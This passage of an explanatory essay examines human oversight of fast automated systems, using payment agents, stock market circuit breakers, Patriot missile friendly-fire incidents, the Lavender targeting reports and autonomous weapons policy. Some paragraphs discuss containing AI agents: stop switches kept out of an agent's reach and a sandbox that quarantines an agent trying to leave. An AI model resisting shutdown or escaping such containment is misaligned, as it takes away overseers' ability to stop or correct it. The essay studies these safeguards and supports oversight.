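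If the payment agent and a checking model both read the same forged invoice, both may accept the account number printed on it. A better second check may be one that doesn't depend on the invoice, such as a simple program that compares the number with the one the company paid last month, or a reviewer who rings the supplier on a phone number from another source.

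## Making slow human control work on fast systems

Calling a supplier takes several minutes, which an overseer with a 30-minute window and a list of alerts may not have. If the company can't make her faster, it can try to give her more time or limit how much goes wrong while she decides.

Suppose the bank agrees to recall payments for up to two hours instead of 30 minutes. The reviewer still receives 36 alerts an hour and can handle 40. The share of cases that take longer than the window falls, by the queue formula, from 13.5% to exp(−(40 − 36) × 2), or about 0.03%. If deciding and getting the money back take five minutes of the window, late cases would cost the company about €11 a day instead of €4,500, with no extra staff.

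Just three more alerts an hour, for a total of 39, would erase this gain, and 13.5% of cases would again take longer than the window. If alerts arrive faster than she can handle them, a longer window only delays the point at which she falls too far behind.

### Holding, staging and undoing

If the bank refuses, the company can hold each payment for 90 minutes before sending it, which also makes two hours in all. But then nearly 12,000 honest payments a day are delayed too. The hold saves about €4,500 a day, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than about 38 cents a payment. Holding only the 360 flagged payments would save as much, and would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than €12.50 a payment. The company can also release each payment as soon as the reviewer clears it, after 15 minutes on average. A payment that nobody has reviewed after 90 minutes goes out anyway.

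A hold helps only with mistakes that someone can see before the action happens. A supplier whose money hasn't arrived, for example, can't tell whether the payment was misdirected or is just being held. If a mistake shows up only after the agent acts, the company has to let the agent act on a small scale first or be able to undo the action.

A company with a new version of the agent could give it 5% of the payments for a week and monitor the results. If a fault makes one payment in 50 wrong, it then costs €2,400 an hour instead of €48,000. The launch takes longer, though, and the company has to run two versions side by side and keep track of which is running where, which Knight Capital's staff did not know. A small stage can also miss rare faults. If the new version doubled the usual error rate, it would make about six wrong payments in a five-day week instead of three, which could easily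 be bad luck. Some faults appear only at scale, such as the robotaxis' requests for help at dark traffic lights.

A single payment can go out in stages too. The agent sends €1, the supplier confirms that it has arrived, and the agent sends the rest. This catches a wrong digit in an account number but not fraud, because a fraudster would also confirm the €1.

Making payments reversible lets the agent work at full speed. Honest suppliers get their money at once, though they can't safely spend it until the recall period is over. But other people may act before a payment is recalled. A thief may move the money, or a supplier may pay her staff with it. Undoing an action can also destroy good work, as when restoring yesterday's database wipes out today's correct entries.

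A spending cap limits what the company can lose while the overseer responds, though it doesn't give her more time. For example, the company might let the agent send at most €20,000 in any 60 minutes to accounts added this week. If the agent sends all of it to a thief and she takes 45 minutes to stop it, the company loses at most €20,000 through those accounts. A cap on the number of payments works the same way. But payments to new suppliers will hit the cap at a busy month-end, and somebody will want to raise it. Ten agents with a cap each can lose ten times as much. Software also has to enforce the cap, or the system can exceed it, as Knight Capital's trading router did.

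### Five seconds in May 2010

An automatic halt stops the system without waiting for a person, which gives people time to work out what is wrong before anything more happens. US stock exchanges adopted halts in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and have changed the rules several times since. Few other automatic halts have been used as much under stress.

In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from several trading firms, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. About 14% of securities fell by more than 10%, and some traded at a single cent.

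The market-wide halt did not trigger because the market had not fallen 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have triggered it. But CME Group, which runs a futures exchange in Chicago, had a separate safeguard on contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. When the contract rapidly fell 5%, its software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then recovered.

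The two US market regulators mention the pause in their joint report on the crash. In its statement on that report, CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders enter, change and cancel orders, which "ultimately" led to the rally. The company was praising its own safeguard, and the recovery may have had other causes. Its explanation is still plausible, because prices were soon back near their earlier levels and buyers therefore had good reason to return once the fall briefly stopped.

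Five seconds is far too short for an overseer to find out what has gone wrong, but it is long enough for trading software, and perhaps a person with an order ready, to respond. If the pause worked, it worked by interrupting a chain reaction. Members of the regulators' advisory committee thought it had worked well that day but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

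### Price bands and longer halts

In 2012 the SEC approved a second layer of protection for individual shares, the "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan. Software refuses trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* gives the limits as 5% either way for the more heavily traded shares and 10% for most others. A heavily traded share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The 15-second wait keeps one odd order from triggering a pause.

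The exchanges also revised the market-wide halt. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, long enough for people to talk to each other and change their plans. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The 7% halt came into use four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Trading halted at | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
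| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%, and kept it open until trading resumed. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds halted automatically, but CME stopped its futures by hand when it heard the announcement on the call. It was about a minute late, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. CME let those trades stand, while the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts.

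The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how those mornings would have gone without a halt. The index fell further after every halt, which isn't a failure in itself, since a halt gives people time but doesn't limit how far prices can fall.

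### When people can see the halt coming

A known threshold might make matters worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens as prices near a halt. Investors would be stuck with their shares during the halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell early. Buyers will take on that risk only at a lower price, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

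The researchers then looked at trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared the threshold, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased. That fits the model, but a market that has already fallen 6% would probably be in turmoil even without a trading halt at 7%.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On March 11 the index fell by 6.07% before turning back, and on the four halt days it kept falling past 7% but stopped short of 13%. These are only five days, and where the index ended up doesn't show whether selling sped up just before the halt. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, tested this more directly with detailed trading data. It found that traders tended to hold back just before the four halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The WFE isn't neutral, because its members run these halts, but its result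 is the best direct evidence from those days. It doesn't show whether the halts were needed. Hui Chen, the model's lead author, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared 7%.

China fared worse with the market-wide halt at 5% that it introduced in January 2016. The halt stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China abolished it soon afterwards. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the process by which trading settles on a price. Chen thinks a threshold should be wide compared with the market's normal swings, and China's swings were already large.

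South Korea's stock market has two layers of trading limits. The first, the "sidecar", temporarily restricts trading by computer programs. The second halts the whole market at falls of 8% and 15% and closes it at 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). By July 30, 2026, the sidecar had taken effect 43 times that year on the main share index, compared with 26 times in the crisis of 2008. After a sidecar, prices often kept plunging until the full halt (Lee, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, 2026). By November the exchange had reached its tenth full halt of the year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). These counts may mostly reflect a turbulent year, but traders probably stop treating a pause as a warning if it comes more than once a week.

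Chen also advises regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working and not to rely on the price level alone. A separate model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports this advice. In that model, a halt triggered by how much prices are swinging has a weaker pull than one triggered by how far they have fallen.

### A stop switch for the payment agent

The payment company could halt its agent when the number of alerts in an hour reaches a set threshold. With 36 alerts an hour on average, a threshold of 45 would stop the agent by chance on nearly every other working day, and staff would soon restart it without checking the alerts. A threshold of 60 would cause a false halt about once in four years. If a faulty import set off 200 extra alerts in an hour, that threshold would still stop the agent after about 15 minutes.

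The magnet effect occurs only when people can see a halt coming and would be worse off because of it. That could happen here if staff know the agent is about to stop and rush their urgent payments through just when the agent is least reliable.

A halt also delays 1,200 payments an hour, nearly all of them correct, and a stopped system can itself do harm, as the robotaxis did at San Francisco's junctions. Somebody then has to decide when to restart, and in July 2026 OpenAI restarted too early. The exchanges rehearse restarting. While preparing a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall, and they later agreed on one.

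A stop switch can also stop too little. Before anyone presses it, the agent may have sent money through two banks and asked another company's agent to ship goods. Stopping the first agent doesn't stop the shipment, and rolling back the company's own records doesn't bring back the money. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes both that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Neither assumption holds well for an agent that adapts and acts through other people's tools. Stop switches and rollbacks need the same kind of boundary, because they work only on what lies inside it.

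The switch also has to be out of the agent's reach. A platform that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in September 2026 runs each agent in a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. That deals with an agent that resists being stopped, but it doesn't undo payments the agent has already made. For irreversible actions, the company needs a hold or a cap in place before the agent acts.

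### Limits set in advance

Baum and Laux go further, suggesting that the speed, opacity and scale of AI agents may leave too little room for overseers who react to what a system does, while limits set in advance remain workable. A person supervising live or reviewing later judges whether a particular decision was acceptable, whereas a person setting limits judges whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, and can take a week to do it. The price bands work this way: people argued for months about whether 5% was right, and software applies the limit they settled on to every trade.

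Baum and Laux say only that this "may" be so and leave the full argument for later work. Whether a limit prevents the harm still depends on what its author anticipated.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Hardly anyone would have thought to forbid live fish, but a list of permitted products would have excluded them along with everything else nobody had imagined, and a spending cap would have limited the loss whatever Claude bought. The objection that people can't foresee everything is therefore strongest against lists of forbidden actions. However, a list of permitted actions can also block useful ones. In an earlier trial at Anthropic, Claude found and stocked speciality drinks that employees wanted, which a strict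 list would have excluded.

Limits also go out of date. In January 1997, US exchanges set their first trading halt at a 350-point fall in the Dow, which was then about 5.4%. By October the index had risen, so a 350-point fall was only 4.5%, and the halt stopped trading on a day when the SEC's staff later saw little need for it. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%, which was too high to stop trading during the Flash Crash. They discovered each problem only when the market fell sharply. The payment agent's limits would also need regular revision, partly because people learn to get round them. A fraudster who discovers that the agent won't pay accounts added in the past week can change the supplier's details and wait eight days.

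### Building the law into the limits

A company's own limits usually apply only within its own systems. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose limits that would stay with an agent across different companies' systems. They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority to act.

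The design starts with a register that ties each agent to a person or company. Each agent carries legal terms that software can read, and a cryptographic link keeps them attached to it. Software checks each action against those terms and against the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Withdrawing the agent's authority is meant to serve as a legal kill switch.

For the payment agent, the terms might make the company responsible for the agent and bar it from sending more than €10,000 to a new payee. A bank that checked the register could refuse a larger payment even if the company's own controls had failed. If the company withdrew the agent's authority, every bank and supplier that checked the register would stop dealing with the agent. This partly solves the problem of agents that act across many systems, although it wouldn't recover money already sent.

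It works only where the other side takes part. A thief has no reason to register an agent, and Blycha and colleagues worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves. The law is also hard to turn into software checks. Software can compare a payment with €10,000, but a duty to take reasonable care requires judgement, and a program can get that judgement wrong, much as Claude Code's check made mistakes about what users had authorised. If many companies relied on the same faulty interpretation, they would all make the same mistake at once.

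Blycha and colleagues say that any economy containing both people and autonomous machines needs infrastructure of this kind to keep functioning. That is a very strong claim for a design that still lacks empirical validation and a formal account of the threats it must withstand, both of which they list as open questions. The register is more promising, since a bank could use it to find out who answers for an agent even if nobody ever managed to translate "reasonable care" into code. Meanwhile, the payment company can already ask its bank to refuse large payments to new accounts, which would set at least one limit that neither the agent nor a hurried employee can change.

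## Weapons, where decisions are both fast and numerous

Giving an overseer time to review a decision is more dangerous for armed forces than for a company. An incoming missile may kill soldiers who wait a minute before firing at it, whereas holding a suspicious payment for an hour means a supplier gets her money late. Armed forces also make some decisions, such as picking targets from intelligence files, in numbers too large for a few officers to examine properly.

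### Why missile defences fire by themselves

Suppose a battery defending an air base detects a ballistic missile 30 kilometres away, falling at 1.5 kilometres a second. The missile will land in 20 seconds. If the interceptor needs half that time to reach it, the crew have ten seconds to notice the missile, understand what it is and decide to fire. A practised crew might manage that once. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew have one second for each, so a gate fails on both time and workload.

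Under live supervision, a late human response can let the weapon fire at the wrong target, but it does not keep the weapon from firing at a real missile. That is a good trade-off if nearly everything that looks like a missile is one.

The American Patriot system, which shoots at both aircraft and missiles, has a gate in semi-automatic mode and works under live supervision in automatic mode. The crew can choose the mode before an attack, so they can make at least that decision without rushing.

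### Three deaths in 2003

On March 23, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like the battery's own.

According to the board of inquiry findings that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's operators saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

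A person chose to fire, so this was a gate. A minute was enough time to decide, but the operators had little to base the decision on. The board found that the computer's criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad, because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. Training had focused on general threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, which might have given the operators a fuller picture of who was in the air.

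The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed if the operators had held their fire. But the operators couldn't know that, and if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. Narrower criteria, which somebody could have set weeks earlier, would have helped them more than having a few extra seconds to decide.

On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts both cases in *Army of None* (2018). By his account, the crew was ordered to ready its launchers and did not mean to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without an operator's approval. An operator had approved the fatal launch in the first case.

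The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in a 2005 report. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane, so even if such errors were very rare, one was likely to kill someone eventually.

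According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriot operated largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that the designers had built the system for, but in 2003 the attacks were light and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

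Involving the crew more makes sense when there are few missiles, because they then have time for each one. Greater involvement also had to come with better information, because the crew that attacked the Tornado were already involved, and the machine's mistaken label was most of the information they had.

### Twenty seconds a target

Lavender, an Israeli system for listing suspected militants in Gaza, raises the problem of numerous decisions instead. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), in +972 Magazine, relies on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system used machine learning to rate how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war.

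By their account, the army checked a few hundred names by hand, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and then let officers rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. He mostly checked that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women, so a woman's name meant a mistake.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or roughly two ten-hour days for ten officers. At half an hour each, the same ten officers would need about six months. These figures are only illustrative, since not every marked person became the target of a strike, but they show how the length of a list can determine the quality of the review.

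If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Checking for women would catch very few of them, because a man who shared a militant's name or was using a militant's old phone would pass. Errors this common should be much easier to find than the payment agent's one in a thousand, so rarity is a poor excuse for missing them. To find them, the officers would have needed evidence that Lavender had not already used and time to open the file.

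No incoming missile forced the officers to hurry, either. They also described software that alerted them when a marked man entered his home, which created a short window for a strike. But someone could have checked whether he was a militant at any time before he got home.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's rules.

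Later that month, the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli colonel described a machine-learning tool that started from known Hamas members and looked for others like them. He said the army had used it during the fighting in 2021. The talk is hard to reconcile with the denial that the army uses AI to identify militants, though it concerned an earlier operation. It does not confirm the 20-second figure, which rests on anonymous testimony. The army's own records could settle much of the two sides' disagreement about the review by showing how long officers spent on each name, which files they opened and how often they refused.

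### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, or even to watch. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

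Many of the directive's requirements apply before anyone uses the weapon. The Pentagon must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and retest it after a change such as new machine learning. Operators need training and a display they can readily understand. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for an urgent military need.

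The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review if an operator supervises them. To qualify, the weapons must defend places or vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and they may select objects but not people as targets. The exemption therefore covers the two situations in which a gate fails, when a person has too little time to decide or too many cases to review.

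Lavender would fit poorly into this policy. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose its targets, however briefly the operator looked at them. Legal experts have also read the directive as excluding decision-support software, which recommends targets to people but does not fire. If they are right, the rules for autonomous weapons would not apply even if a system supplied thousands of names and an officer spent 20 seconds on each.

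The latest revision of the directive took effect on January 25, 2023. Since then the White House has ordered the review mentioned earlier, and Congress has tightened its supervision. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and, under a more recent law, tell Congress about any waiver.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's group of experts agreed that human control and judgement are needed. The group also agreed that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, through measures taken before or during a weapon's use, so limits set in advance count as control under its wording.

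Hopes for a binding treaty rose in October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries backed a UN resolution on October 29. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had already proposed two years of negotiations, with fifteen days of talks each year, to produce a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference that ended in Geneva on November 21 produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the mandate. The US preferred voluntary norms,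 while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one, called the mandate diluted. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome. It again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which is also the subject of a moral theory.

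The result is an agreement to draft a text, which is more than these talks had produced in a decade. The hardest question may be what the text will cover. China says it supports a ban, but Breaking Defense explains that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. That definition excludes a Patriot in automatic mode and almost any other weapon with a working off switch. A ban on those terms would not restrict weapons under live human supervision, even if that supervision is only nominal.

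### What the US and China said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later spoke of no major operation starting without a human involved.

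Under the first promise, a person would take part in every decision to fire an interceptor, while under the second she might approve an operation on Monday and leave thousands of smaller decisions to software until Friday. The word "involved" is also imprecise, since a person is involved in some way under all four oversight arrangements. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

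The military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) China has committed in writing to keeping AI "always under human control", but this commitment concerns AI in general and does not mention who approves a strike. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the phrase from China's account of an earlier summit in September, and *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports it in China's account of the November meeting too.

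The narrower promise from 2024 is firmer. Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). It was probably an easier promise to make, because decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare and leaders have strong reasons to keep them for themselves. Neither country has gone as far on conventional weapons. Both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, although China's delegate spoke there in favour of "human-centered" military AI.

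### The dispute over "human on the loop"

All of these texts promise human involvement without saying how much a person could change. Critics make the same complaint about the phrase "human on the loop". *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Carnegie Council, 2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, argues that "in the loop" was once an engineering term for a person who could halt a system, and that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further from the system.

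Some of the essay's reasons are familiar, such as boredom, network delays, fading skills and speed. It adds that a weapon's "loop" includes its sensors, data and software as well as the moment of firing, and that no single person understands all of these. The person overseeing the weapon also needs enough standing to be heard when she objects.

The essay's model overseer is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack was false. According to the essay, Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas today's systems decide in milliseconds. He also had an independent reason to doubt the computer. He later explained that the warning showed only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve many more. The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado had one minute and no comparable reason to doubt their system.

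Defenders of supervised autonomy reply that nothing else works against a fast attack. If ten missiles will land in 20 seconds, requiring a person to approve each interceptor means accepting that some missiles will get through. The people under the missiles are entitled to a defence too, and an operator who can stop the battery after one bad shot can still prevent a second. Some philosophers go further, arguing that weapons without any live oversight can be permissible.

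The defenders are right about missile defence, but the critics are right to object to the phrase "on the loop", which covers both an operator with half an hour to cancel an attack and one with half a second, who can't affect that shot at all. The second operator still makes real decisions, such as when to switch on automatic mode, what the computer may treat as a missile and when to cease fire. Calling her "on the loop" for each shot implies control she lacks and draws attention away from the decisions she can make well. The essay similarly asks for experts to take part throughout a system's design and use, and for someone to ask first whether automation is the right choice. It goes too far in suggesting that people supervising a running system will almost never be able to stop it, because some systems do leave enough time.

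Defenders of speed don't always say that their argument applies only to weapons that shoot down other weapons, where waiting gets people killed and the targets are mostly objects. It doesn't justify a 20-second review of a name on a target list, because the person named is not an incoming threat.

Supervision also needs a working connection, and enemies jam radio links. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has proved the claim. A Ukrainian drone maker said the weapon has no link, not even video, and attacks whatever it finds in a chosen area. With such a drone, the last human decisions are where to send it and whether to launch.

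## The ethics of choosing an oversight mode

Even if a drone with no radio link killed fewer bystanders than a human crew would, many people would still object to it. They may want someone to answer for each death, or believe that a person should make such decisions whatever the results. The rule for when a gate is worthwhile leaves out both concerns, because it only weighs the harm a review prevents against the review's downsides.

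The omission hardly matters for the payment agent, because the company bears both the €2,000 loss when a payment goes wrong and the cost of the reviewer, and can weigh one against the other. But if a city uses similar software to decide housing benefit applications, the city saves the reviewer's wages, while a family that the software wrongly refuses may lose its home.

### Who answers for the harm

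In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Even its maker cannot fully predict what such a machine will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself, found that none could fairly be blamed, and concluded that using such weapons in war would be wrong.

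A gate could close the responsibility gap, since the person who approved the action can answer for it, but some philosophers doubt that the gap is large. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, cites an argument by Köhler and colleagues that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of cases. The payment agent example supports this argument. Nobody can say which of tomorrow's payments will go wrong, but the company knows that about 12 will. A manager who lets the agent pay anyone any amount knows enough to answer for the losses, whether or not she sees any of the payments.

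A responsibility gap is more plausible when a system fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect. But then the person who approved the system's action probably had no reason to expect the failure either. Because she signed off, the victim knows whom to complain to, but signing off doesn't make her at fault.

How much she can answer for also depends on what she was able to change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, analyse this with an idea from the theory of computation, the "oracle", which is something outside a program that the program can consult for an answer. They treat the AI system as the program and the person as its oracle, and illustrate the possibilities with a route planner:

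- In *trivial monitoring*, the planner proposes one route and the driver can only take it or leave it. Nothing she does affects how the planner works out the route.
- In an *endpoint action*, the planner offers several routes and she picks one.
- In *involved interaction*, the planner keeps asking her about the trip, and each answer can change what it does next. It may end up suggesting the train.

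When a system consults its human overseer more often, she has more influence over the result and more chances to spot a problem. But each answer she gives also sends the computation down a different branch, which makes the outcome harder to predict and to explain afterwards. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between explaining what a system did and attributing responsibility for it is unavoidable.

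A reviewer who can only approve or refuse the agent's payments is doing trivial monitoring, even though no payment goes through without her approval. She can be held responsible for letting a payment through, but hardly for how the agent chose the account number. Involved interaction would give her a larger share in the decision but take far more of her time per payment.

### Being judged by a person

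An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case is a good argument for a human judge, who can listen to an applicant, learn something that isn't in the database, and give reasons.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes her case seriously but rejects a general right to a human decision. He looks at decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail. He argues that where people and software can do the same task, the software often makes fewer mistakes, and a person who can overrule it may add errors. In one study he cites, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate.

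Huq's broader example is criminal sentencing. US federal judges had to follow a set of guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. Differences in sentencing between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq concedes that unequal sentences are not always unjust, but it would be hard to call this result a success for treating defendants as individuals.

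He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A claimant may have to explain her failings to a powerful stranger who decides her case in minutes and may dislike her, so she might prefer an impersonal answer from a machine. A person also does not always give her better reasons, since a court's procedures can baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm can. She has no right to mercy from anyone, even if she hopes a human will grant it.

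Much of this argument relies on counting errors, but a total can hide which kinds of error were made. Say the housing software refuses 200 of 1,000 applications, 30 of them wrongly, and a reviewer has to confirm every refusal. She corrects 15 of the 30 mistakes but also overturns 17 of the 170 correct refusals. The city now makes 32 errors on these applications instead of 30, but only half as many families wrongly go without help. Huq himself says the overall mix of wrongful decisions is what counts. A city that thinks an undeserved payment is less bad than an undeserved eviction should keep the reviewer.

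Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that use flawed human judgement to justify handing decisions to machines. They say that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, and would keep machines away from ethically charged judgements and from decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict. For other decisions, he prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality.

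These exceptions leave more room for human decisions than Huq's conclusion suggests. Predicting whether a tenant will pay her rent is different from deciding whether it is fair for the city to overlook a deadline she missed because her child was in hospital. Such questions of fairness can arise in an otherwise routine application. A sensible arrangement might let software make the prediction and send the question of fairness to a person.

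How strongly people want a human judge may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public may in time call for government decisions made by AI. But a human gate also limits how much a government can do, and that advantage doesn't depend on preferences or accuracy. An army that had to spend half an hour on every name on a target list, for example, would have to shorten the list. Huq gives the example of lethal drones, where if keeping a person in the decision meant fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, that could be a reason to keep her.

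### The people who wait

Delay harms people too. If a person must approve every housing decision and this adds two weeks to each, 1,000 applicants wait a total of 2,000 extra weeks so that the reviewer can correct 15 wrong refusals, or about 133 weeks per correction. If the reviewer has to approve only the refusals, the added wait falls to about 27 weeks per correction, and the 800 successful applicants get their money at once.

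People tend to notice these costs less than a machine's mistakes. A family that spends two extra weeks on a friend's sofa may never learn why and, unlike a family that software wrongly refuses, has no letter to show a journalist.

People can also be harmed when a human makes a worse decision than the software would have. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people decide where to look, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had good reasons for wanting a say in where the city dug, but the change harmed the households whose defective pipes stayed in the ground, and those households had not necessarily asked for it.

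The choice of oversight mode also affects the people who do the reviewing. At the payment company's gate, each of the 38 reviewers would check about 316 payments a day and come across a wrong one every three days or so. The cost rule includes their wages, but not what it is like to spend years on monotonous work that they will probably do badly. A company should be as hesitant to create such a job for oversight as it would be for any other purpose.

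### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a demand for something close to a gate. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined it, and in 2013 the group called for such control over "individual attacks" by autonomous weapons. Wood (2026), a philosopher of military ethics, complains that the early texts hardly explained the phrase.

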